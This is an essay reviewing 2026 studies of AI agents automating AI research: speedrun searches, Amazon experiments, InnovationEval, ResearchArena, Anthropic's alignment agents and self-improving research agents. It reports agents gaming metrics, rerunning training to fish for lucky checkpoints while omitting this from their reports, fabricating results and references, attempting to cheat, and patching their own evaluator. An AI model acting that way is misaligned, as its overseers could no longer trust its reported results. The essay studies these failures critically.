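| Fable 5 | 811 | 8.7 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 50% |
| Opus 5 | 292 | 2.9 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 713 | 5.1 | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 49% |
| Opus 4.8 | 427 | 3.0 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 963 | 6.1 | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 52% |
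| Sonnet 5 | 213 | 2.0 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 92% |
| Grok 4.5 | 399 | 2.7 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 76% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 489 | 3.7 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 8.4% | 86% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 187 | 1.6 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7.2% | 100% |

Muse Spark 1.1 is the clearest case of a search that kept running after it had largely stopped improving. It gained 50 steps on the first day and eight more over the next 2.7 days. Kimi K2.7 gained nothing after the first day, although its run was short. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more experiments than Fable 5 but made less than half as much progress, so the number of experiments alone does not explain the difference.

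Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with similar ideas and differed mainly in how they tested them. Weaker models abandoned a whole family of methods after one unlucky run, or took their own programming errors as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique that way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments. They also retested ideas that had failed, because a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. When Fable 5 could find no more gains from single changes, it started testing pairs of changes that were harmful alone but helpful together. One late retest saved 31 steps. Retesting probably explains much of why Fable 5 stayed productive for so long, since every change to the recipe gave it a reason to try old ideas again.

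For most models, the researchers started at least three runs, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising. This selection makes gains look more concentrated in the first day than they would be in a typical run. It also makes the final results better than a single attempt would probably achieve. Two runs of the same model with the same software differed by about 54 steps at the 24-hour mark. The researchers' decisions also affected how long the runs lasted, and several weaker models were still running when the table appeared.

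The runs nearly meet the definition of unattended, because people did not approve or correct individual experiments. But people chose which runs to continue, restarted some of them, and adjusted the launching and monitoring software along the way. A language model audited every run hourly until it had produced hundreds of reports without finding cheating. After that, the researchers checked for cheating only when they looked at progress or exported the records. Whenever an agent got stuck, it received the original instruction again.

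An earlier attempt needed much more human help. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, worked on the same contest for two weeks and made about 10,000 training runs. People stepped in about 100 times, mostly just to check what an agent was doing, but sometimes to enforce the rules, steer an agent away from a method it had focused on too much, or restart it. Claude Code kept stopping to ask for directions and lost about 22 hours that way in its first session. Codex never stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

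Both agents beat the human record at the time, 2,990 steps, and Claude Code got down to 2,930. They relied on ideas from human competitors, whose entries they could read online. When the researchers told them to try only new ideas, neither improved on the baseline. By August, Fable 5 could beat 2,930 without internet access, although it too used techniques similar to published ones.

Running a search also costs money, so it can stop being worthwhile while it is still finding improvements. In July, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. It estimated that each further 1% improvement to the nanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent whose gains shrink as quickly as Fable 5's did after the first day may become less cost-effective than people while its record is still improving.

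### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Unlike the speedrun, commercial research often has no short experiments, no single fixed score and no known better answer. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied Karpathy's loop to Amazon's book recommendations for twelve weeks, running more than 220 experiments on two systems.

The retrieval system represents each book as a list of 128 numbers, so that books bought by the same customers have similar lists. Its score is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books closest to one they bought. An experiment took between 9 and 19 hours on several GPUs. Engineers had spent four weeks building the version that the agents had to beat.

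| Who worked on the retrieval system | Best score |
|---|---|
| Engineers, by hand | 3.79% |
| One agent, changing only settings and architecture | 3.73% |
| One agent, rewriting the whole training script | 4.17% |
| The same, plus an agent that repairs the code before each run | 5.48% |
| The same, plus a critic | 6.90% |

The critic was another language model, which intervened only when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five experiments. It suggested a new direction in a few sentences. When the score stalled at 5.48%, the main agent was still trying different ways to combine compressed descriptions of the books. The critic attributed the stall to the input and suggested representing each book by the books customers buy with it. The score rose to 5.98% within three experiments, and later work on the same idea raised it to 6.90%.

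That figure is the best result from 11 test dates, and the average was 6.18%. The team added the agents one after another during the campaign and had no control, so extra experiments may explain part of the rise. Chandran and colleagues argue against this explanation because the single agent had stayed at 4.17% no matter how many experiments it ran.

The cataloguing system gives each book a short code, with similar books sharing the first part of it. Its experiments took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. The main score, coherence, measures how alike the books in each group are. An agent working alone raised it from 0.348 to 0.691. People then redirected the search three times, and the score went to 0.692, then 0.633, then 0.735. The agent made nearly nine tenths of the overall gain before people intervened, and the rest came only after they changed what it was working on.

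The campaign was a series of much shorter runs. The retrieval system went through at least 60 experiments in six runs, an average of about ten per run, or four to eight days if they ran one after another. The cataloguing runs also averaged about ten experiments, which take between one and nine hours. People rewrote the cataloguing agent's instructions between runs. They also had to intervene during one run, after 11 experiments in a row failed because the batch was too large for the evaluator to process within its ten-minute limit. The agent had not recognised that the problem was outside its own code.

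Some of the unattended work was very good. During an unrelated experiment, the retrieval agent found that the system covered only about 17% of the books because the rest had no record of being bought with others. Without being asked, it wrote a method that placed the missing books by their text, and the next version covered all of them. The agent could find the problem only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

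### Why searches stall

Agents forget or ignore what they have learned. The cataloguing agent's instructions warned it not to train for 100 passes through the data, because earlier runs had failed that way. It did so at least six times, arguing that the context had changed. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes a related waste in tree search, where each branch rediscovers facts that apply to the whole problem. Forgetting matters more in a longer search, because the agent has more past failures it could repeat. Toledo and colleagues found that removing an agent's memory barely affected its results, but their runs lasted only a day.

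Fable 5's retests show that simply banning repeated tests would be a mistake, because a change that failed under an old recipe may succeed under a new one. A useful memory therefore has to record the conditions of each test as well as its result, and the agent has to judge whether those conditions have changed enough to justify a retest.

An agent can remember everything it has tried and still lack variety in its ideas. *Recovering Wasted Compute* reports that language models often write nearly the same program again and again, so a tree with dozens of branches may contain only a few distinct ideas. In one cataloguing run at Amazon, the agent ran five consecutive experiments on the same architecture and did not recognise that it had stopped making progress, even though all the scores were within 0.008 of each other.

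Sometimes the search space is too narrow. The retrieval agent could not beat the engineers while it was limited to settings and architecture, but did once it could rewrite the whole script. A flat curve alone is not enough to tell whether the space is exhausted or the searcher is stuck. In the speedrun, the human record of 2,600 steps shows that the agents, at about 3,240, still had much room to improve. The cataloguing system may have reached a real limit. In more than 150 experiments, no version met the targets for coherence, genre purity and group size at once, and people eventually designed a solution outside the model.

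Noise slows a search as the gains shrink, even when good ideas remain. Averaging n training runs reduces the random error by a factor of √n, so confirming a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. Agents can partly offset this by reusing the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. In 42 of Prime Intellect's runs, the agent worked out that the loss varies much less when the seed is reused. It could then compare two recipes on a shared seed and detect smaller differences with the same number of training runs.

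### Would better models or parallel agents keep going?

The speedrun results give considerable support to the objection that these faults belong to particular models, and that the next ones will stall later or not at all. After 24 hours, Kimi K3 had saved 155 steps, compared with 50 for Kimi K2.7, and Opus 5 had saved 245, compared with 110 for Opus 4.8. Claude Code tended to stop for directions in May but ran autonomously for long periods in August, though the set-up had changed as well as the models. The August test did not include GPT-6 Astra or other newer models, so its results probably understate what is possible now.

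Better software also helps a search run unattended. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes a system for commercial recommendation models, where one research cycle often takes three to seven days. The system gives agents on different servers a shared memory, lets them recover from failures across sessions, and is designed to avoid the delay of running every experiment one after another. A few sentences from Amazon's critic, a second model, can restart a stalled search, so a person is not always needed to redirect it.

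Parallel agents help only as far as their ideas differ. Suppose each agent has a one-in-ten chance of finding the next improvement this week. Ten agents with independent ideas have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If all ten try the same idea, the chance is still 10%. Agents can also interfere with each other's work. One agent in Prime Intellect's experiment found that its code had changed unexpectedly, and suspected that a helper it had launched was editing the same files. Parallel agents also help little when each improvement has to build on the last.

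It is less clear that better models will remove the need for a person to question the metric. The cataloguing agent raised coherence by splitting the books into ever smaller groups, until many groups at the deeper levels held a single book and the codes were useless for browsing. People noticed, limited the number of levels and added another measure. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the system cannot run "completely hands-free" because the agent never checks whether its metric is the right one.

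METR's November tests suggest that newer models still have this weakness. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models may still have improved on simpler cases, since designing an evaluation for METR is harder than noticing that groups of one book are useless. But an unattended search can keep running on a flawed metric, whereas a crash or a shortage of ideas would stop it. If nobody had looked at the book groups, the agent could have kept splitting them, and its log would have recorded each split as an improvement.

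## How to tell a new training method from tuning or error

A search log lists every change that improved the score. Some are new methods, but others are better settings for an old method, or only appeared to help because of luck or a measurement error. The second premise of the worry, that a search finds real improvements, depends on how many of the logged changes hold up when checked more closely.

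A change counts as a new training method if it meets four conditions. The first is that the gain repeats on new random seeds, because two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses. The essay *An apple picking model for AI R&D* notes that the changes that worked in Karpathy's autoresearch included changes to the random seed. A lucky seed lowers the loss of one run but doesn't help train any other model.

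The gain also has to hold on tests that the search never used. Rerunning with new seeds does not test this, because a change that happens to suit the validation text will score well on that text whatever the seed.

A new training method also has to work on larger models, where gains from tuning often disappear. A learning rate that suits a model with 50 million parameters is usually too high for one with 5 billion, so an improvement from tuning it can be real but limited to small models.

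Finally, the method must not already be in the literature. Language models learn from a large share of published research, so an agent can reproduce a known technique under a new name.

Even when a change seems to pass all four, its gain can come from tuning. Suppose an agent invents an optimizer, tries 50 learning rates for it, and compares the best result with the old optimizer at its original rate. The new one may win only because nobody tuned the old one. A fair comparison gives both optimizers the same number of trials.

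### The best of a hundred useless changes

Take a search that tests 100 changes, none of which does anything. The scores still differ, because training is random. Assume that they follow a normal distribution around the baseline's true average, with standard deviation σ, and write Φ(z) for the share of that distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the average. The chance that all 100 scores stay below that point is

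P(best of 100 < z) = Φ(z)^100

The best of 100 useless changes typically looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than the baseline (the median is 2.46 and the mean is 2.51). In a single planned experiment, luck would produce such a result only about 0.6% of the time.

| Useless changes tested | Average apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 σ |
| 100 | 2.51 σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24 σ |
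| 10,000 | 3.85 σ |

A greedy loop makes this luck look like steady progress. Its first record is a single run of the baseline. If none of the changes has any effect, the k-th change beats the record with probability 1/(k + 1), since any of the k + 1 runs so far is equally likely to be the best. Over 100 changes, the log would therefore show an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 4.2, successive improvements.

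The remedy is to rerun the winner with new seeds and ignore its original score. On average, a useless change then scores the same as the baseline. Averaging four new runs halves the random error, so an average gain of 2.5 σ across them would be five standard errors from zero, which luck almost never produces. Including the original score would bias the result, because one lucky run at 2.5 σ and one new run at zero average 1.25 σ, which still looks like a gain.

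Reruns also discard real improvements. Suppose that five of the 100 changes really improve the score, each by one σ. The search reruns only the changes that first score above 2 σ, on average 2.2 useless ones and 0.8 real ones. It runs each four more times and keeps those whose new average exceeds one σ, which leaves about 0.05 useless changes and 0.4 real ones. Nearly nine in ten of the survivors are real, compared with about one in four before the reruns, but the search has lost more than four and a half of the five real improvements.

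When agents compare two recipes on the same seed, some noise remains because GPUs do not give exactly the same loss when they repeat a run. Prime Intellect found this in its speedrun experiment. A gain on one seed may also be specific to that seed, so the final check still needs new seeds.

Checking a result properly takes a lot of computing. PreTrainBench, a benchmark for agents that train models, gives them 16 GPUs for 24 hours, or 384 GPU-hours. A full nanochat run takes 14.4 GPU-hours, so that would be enough for 26 runs. An agent that ran each recipe eight times, as the speedrun rules require, could test only three recipes.

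Held-out tests guard against the other source of false gains, the tendency of a long search to gradually fit its own validation data. They work only if they aren't used to choose the winner. If a researcher runs 20 equally good finalists on a held-out test and picks the best, its score will be about 1.9 standard deviations too high on average, and the researcher will need another test to get an unbiased score.

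The same arithmetic applies to news of AI successes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. This can work because peer review is noisy. When two committees at the AI conference NeurIPS reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. A single success can also be misleading. In *ResearchGym*, an agent using GPT-5 surpassed the solution from a highlighted paper at ICML, another leading conference, in one run, but it improved on the supplied baseline in only 1 of 15 evaluations.

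### Reward hacking, from EURISKO to research agents

Reward hacking also produces false gains, but systematically rather than by luck. The classic case is EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It consisted of rules of thumb for discovering new concepts, and some of the rules could write or alter others. Each rule had a numerical worth that rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery.

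EURISKO produced some real discoveries. Lenat used it to design an unusual fleet that won a national wargame tournament in 1981. He checked its results about every twelve hours and later claimed roughly 60% of the credit for the win.

One of the rules in Lenat's program EURISKO soon reached almost the maximum worth, and at first Lenat could not see why. Whenever another rule found something valuable, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat struggled to prevent this kind of trick because the rules could alter any code in the program, including new safeguards. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rules could not change it.

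The rule survived because the program favoured anything with a high score attached, which required no intent to cheat. Modern search loops protect their scoring code to prevent this kind of exploit, but that protection stops only direct tampering. Without touching the scoring code, an agent can run a useless method ten times and report only the best result, which will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than the baseline.

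### InnovationEval and the search for a new technique

Agents did something very similar in InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can invent a training technique as good as one that people invented. Owen and Bye (2026) describe early results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which Epoch AI published in October. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new technique for post-training (the stages after pretraining) and had to beat a strong existing baseline. The human technique used for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

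The main measure is the agent's improvement over the baseline as a share of SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol reached 35%. But its method slowed training considerably, and some of the score came from techniques outside the task's rules. When Epoch AI compared results after similar training times and counted only the part within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have copied that part from earlier methods it had access to, so it failed the fourth condition as well. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

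Both models reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some metrics, while Sol's left them out. Both reports also described their new mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

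Owen and Bye say the reruns were probably reward hacking, although they could not tell how far they reflected deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, a company that wants to use the results has to check every claim, which removes much of the benefit of automating the research.

By the time Epoch AI finished its report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble making a known one work.

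These results cover only one technique, and the comparison is demanding because SDPO is a published success. Researchers who used as much computing on ideas that failed are much less likely to have published. The result for Fable 5 may also understate the abilities of Anthropic's best systems, because Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, with recent models doing far better than those of a year earlier would have done.

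### Research questions without a score

InnovationEval gave the agents a number to improve, but much of AI research starts without one. Kirgis and colleagues designed "shadow evaluations" to test agents on this kind of research. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but had not yet made them public. An agent received each paper's central question and tried to write its own publishable paper. One of the original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

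One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was designed for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, additional GPU credits, and full internet access.

The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty GPU servers, although most of the researchers Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first ideas were also sensible and resembled those the human researchers had started with.

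The agents then abandoned their best ideas on very little evidence. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it began a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for offered no advantage. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called that conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy.

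An agent can also make the reverse of a greedy loop's error and discard good ideas. An improvement of one standard deviation passes a single test at two standard deviations only 16% of the time, so an agent that drops every idea that fails one such test will drop about five out of six good ideas of that size. Small experiments cause both errors, because noise can make a useless change look good when an agent tries many and can hide a good idea that it tests only once.

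Feedback did not help the agents much. AI reviewers found many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also ignored instructions about page limits and exploration time, and neither agent spent half of its language-model budget. A repeat of the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way, although that agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

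But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence was negative. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. The results may differ from InnovationEval's partly because the agents had no single number to inflate, but with so few runs the difference could also be chance.

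Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, neither rejection was borderline, and the criticisms from AI reviewers make it less likely that the human reviewers were just protecting their own approach.

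*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on ResearchArena, which provides a larger sample with older models. Three agents each chose questions, ran experiments and wrote papers in 13 areas of computer science, three times per area. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. The researchers checked every paper against its code and logs and repeatedly found fabricated results, experiments too small to support the conclusions, and mismatches between the plan and what the agent did.

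| Share of papers with the problem | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or methods that do not match the code and logs | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too small | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Codex rarely reported anything false, but it often presented its work as a pilot study and so avoided claims that needed stronger evidence. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, and spent the least time on its papers. It sometimes reported results for comparisons it had never run.

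Most of this could not be seen in the papers themselves. An automatic reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, and gave human submissions to the ICLR conference 5.42. When AI reviewers could also see the code and logs, the three agents' averages fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Zhang and colleagues reran the GPU-based topics with Codex on newer, faster chips, and its average score fell slightly.

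### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Agents have done much better in two Anthropic studies that gave them a clear score and quick experiments. In the April 2026 study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, the measure was

share of gap closed = (new method − weak supervisor) / (correct answers − weak supervisor)

Each term is a test score, and "correct answers" means the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model scored 80% after training on correct answers, a method that reached 79.4% would close 97% of the gap, the same share the agents closed. The two human researchers closed 23%, which would correspond to a score of 64.6%.

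The comparison favors the agents because they worked 800 cumulative hours, many times what two people work in a week. Their method also did not meet the third condition when Anthropic tried it on production-scale models. A technique can close nearly all of the gap between two particular small models by relying on peculiarities of those models.

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published in August), tested transfer much more thoroughly. Agents trained small models to stop ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deceiving users, agreeing with false beliefs, or obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each behavior, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each experiment trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

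The agents tried to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The software calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and only 5% on a third, the ordinary average would be 55%, but the geometric mean is 32%. An agent therefore gained little from improving on one benchmark while neglecting another.

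Other rules made cheating and wishful thinking harder. Before each experiment, the agent wrote a short description of the method and could not revise the description after seeing the result. A second AI checked that the code matched the description and used no benchmark data. The software also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. If the methods had no effect, the chance of ten successes out of ten would be about one in a thousand. The researchers then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another test. They ran simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the chosen methods again did better than the original models in almost every case. But when agents optimised only one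 benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used. This is much better evidence of transfer than the April study provided, but the original models had only about two to seven billion parameters, so the methods may still fail in a leading commercial model. In separate week-long runs, agents improved models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but they optimised those models directly, so these runs do not test transfer.

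The comparison with people is weaker. Anthropic collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not see any results or revise their ideas, and the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150. If every method were equally good and each score came from one training run, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above average by luck. The best human idea would score only about 0.6 above average by luck, because there were about four ideas per failure and each had three training runs.

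Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest instead that people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. The language model cost about $4 an hour, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour.

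It is less certain whether the methods were new. An AI judge gave the winning methods for two of the failures novelty scores of 39 and 42, close to the 36 and 41 it gave the human ideas. When the researchers accepted only methods that the judge considered novel, the scores rose to 64 and 66. But an AI judge may miss an old idea under a new name, and the agents in InnovationEval overstated their originality by renaming old ideas.

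The agents also tried to cheat. A headline from the news site Four Signals, *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026), gives the rate as 2.4%. If that is a share of the methods, it would mean three or four attempts to cheat for every 150 methods, enough to spoil an unmonitored search that kept only the highest-scoring method.

### Would a search that only tunes still matter?

A company that wants a better model does not need the improvement to be original. Karpathy described autoresearch's adjustments as "real", though not novel or ground-breaking, and they made nanochat faster to train. Small gains also add up. If each cuts the computing needed for training by 1%, 69 of them cut it by half. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily raising well-defined scores.

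This reply is right about the second premise, which requires real gains but not new ideas. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel left the mathematics unchanged, and Google still had good reason to use it. The fourth condition matters more to whether people can follow the search, because when an agent applies a known technique, its supervisors can usually learn how the technique works from the original papers.

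A search that only tunes will eventually slow down. Once the learning rate is at its best value, adjusting it further gains nothing, and two changes that each save 1% may save less than 2% together because they fix the same inefficiency. According to the summary of *NanoGPT-Bench* on the link site backlist, coding agents mostly adjusted settings and recovered only 9.3% of the progress that people had made on a months-long task. Fable 5 closed most of the human gap in Prime Intellect's speedrun, which had different rules and a different starting point, so agents are not always confined to tuning. New architectures and optimizers also bring new settings to adjust, so tuning is likely to help most just after someone introduces a new method, and less as that method matures.

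### Why the results differ so much

The studies point in different directions mainly because they set different kinds of task.

| Study | How the agents could tell whether an idea worked | What they had to beat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor, April 2026 | A fixed score | The weak supervisor and two people | 97% of the gap closed, without clean transfer |
| Ten alignment failures | A fixed score after about 30 minutes of training | Small models without the extra training | Gains on all ten, including on unseen tests |
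| InnovationEval | Fixed metrics, with 3,000 GPU-hours in total | A strong baseline and a published technique | At most 15% of the human gain |
| Shadow evaluations | Their own judgement and AI reviews | The standard of a leading conference | Both papers rejected |
| ResearchArena | Their own judgement | The standard of a leading conference | None of 117 papers good enough |

Agents do well when they can measure success, but badly when they have to decide what counts as success. This pattern explains most of the results in the table, but not those from InnovationEval, where agents did badly despite clear metrics. InnovationEval required them to improve on a strong baseline with a technique that was new to them. In the study of ten alignment failures, they started from small models with obvious faults, could borrow freely from published methods, and could test about 150 ideas. Room for improvement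 and quick experiments seem to matter as much as a clear score.

The strong results may therefore be better evidence about improving a neglected part of an AI system than about improving a recipe that experts have refined for years. Leading companies have both. Much low-level code is closer to the first kind, as are safety problems with good benchmarks, while inventing a better optimizer for a large model is closer to InnovationEval.

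A reliable AI judge of research could shift this boundary by giving open-ended questions a score. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewing tool correctly rejected every draft, but Kirgis and colleagues note that a judge that rejects everything would have done the same. The text-only reviewer in ResearchArena was too lenient. By Zhang and colleagues' reading of its reviews, it would have accepted 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected. A search that used this reviewer as its evaluator would learn to write papers that look convincing, whether or not their experiments had worked.

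## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

The third premise of the worry is that each improvement speeds up the search, shortening the wait for later ones. A search can find many real improvements without getting any faster. Improvement is repeated when the same searcher finds one gain after another, and recursive when those gains also make the searcher better at searching. Fable 5's record in Prime Intellect's speedrun was repeated improvement, because the recipe it improved trained a different and much smaller model. Fable 5 was no better at research on the last day than on the first, and its daily gains shrank.

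*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can fill many baskets from the lower branches, but picking apples doesn't make it taller, so it slows down once those branches are bare.

The number of improvements in a log is weak evidence of whether each one speeds up the next. A direct test would give the searcher's original and self-improved versions the same starting point and budget, then compare how quickly they find further gains.

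### An agent that rewrites a research agent

Weco AI, which makes the research agent AIDE, has come closest to running that test. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which puts one search loop inside another. An inner agent works on research and programming tasks. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, including the rules for which attempt to build on and what to remember. It then runs the new version on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed budget, and keeps the rewrite only if the average score on hidden data goes up. The language models stay the same, with Claude Opus 4.7 used for the outer agent and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash for the inner one.

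In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. A search through 100 useless changes would record about four improvements by chance, so the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of real improvement. The results on benchmarks that were not used to select rewrites are more convincing.

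| Benchmark (higher is better) | Starting agent | After eight days | Agent built by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine learning contests (MLE-bench) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Machine learning research tasks (FML-bench) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The rewritten agent clearly beat the engineers' version on programming contests and weather forecasting, and roughly tied it on the other two tests. The weather result comes from a single task with three runs per agent, but the rewritten agent found nearly the same solution every time, while the engineers' agent found a comparable one at most once.

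Most of the changes addressed familiar weaknesses of search loops. The starting agent was greedy and sent the language model its full history with every request. The rewritten agent switches between five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best program. It also sends a short summary instead of the full history, which made typical requests 7 to 50 times shorter, so the agent could make more attempts on the same budget. These gains partly depend on the language model. With Fable 5 in place of Gemini 3 Flash, the rewritten agent showed no clear advantage on MLE-bench.

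Reward hacking also fell, although the outer agent had not selected for that. Srikanth and colleagues measured it on GPU kernels. The agents could see how fast a kernel ran in an isolated test, and the researchers then put the same kernel into a real training program. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel looked more than 2% faster in isolation but then crashed or lost over half of that gain in training. The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) to 32% (12 cases), compared with 39% (15 cases) for the engineers' agent. Luck could easily explain the three-case lead over the engineers' agent, but it is less likely to explain the fall from 21 to 12. The definition also includes kernels that happened to suit the isolated test without the agent trying to cheat.

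One of the rewrites changed how the agent's own work was scored. A scoring script crashed whenever a single test failed, so the agent patched it. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the fault rather than exploiting it. But a loop that can repair its evaluator may also be able to weaken it, and some of the rise in the score may have come from the patch.

Weco's engineers built the outer agent used for all eight days. The run was therefore repeated improvement in the sense used here, although Srikanth and colleagues call it recursive because each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next. They tested recursion separately, in what they call an ignition test, by comparing the version from step 47 with the engineers' agent when each served as the outer agent. Both started from the same inner agent and completed three runs of 50 steps.

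The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, while the engineers' agent needed about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the comparison inconclusive. With three runs each, only a large difference would have been detectable. More runs would cost too much, they write, so even a company that builds such a loop may struggle to find out whether it is recursive.

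### The growth model

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why an intelligence explosion might not follow once machines can design better machines, though I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. The paper starts from a standard economic model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995.

Let A be software efficiency. If A doubles, a company needs half as much compute to train a model of a given ability. Let R be research input, the total effort that goes into finding improvements. The growth rate of A is then

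g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research input speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice the input gives twice the pace. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to happen in order. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. In fields from agriculture to computer chips, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

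Suppose that people do the research and that R grows at a steady rate n. Growth in A is steady when the extra effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty, which means λn = βg. Rearranging gives

λ/β = g/n

This ratio is called the returns to research. Economists can estimate it from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Writing R = kA gives

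g = c × k^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ/β is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. If the ratio is 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If it is below 1, growth slows, even though AI does all the work and still finds improvements.

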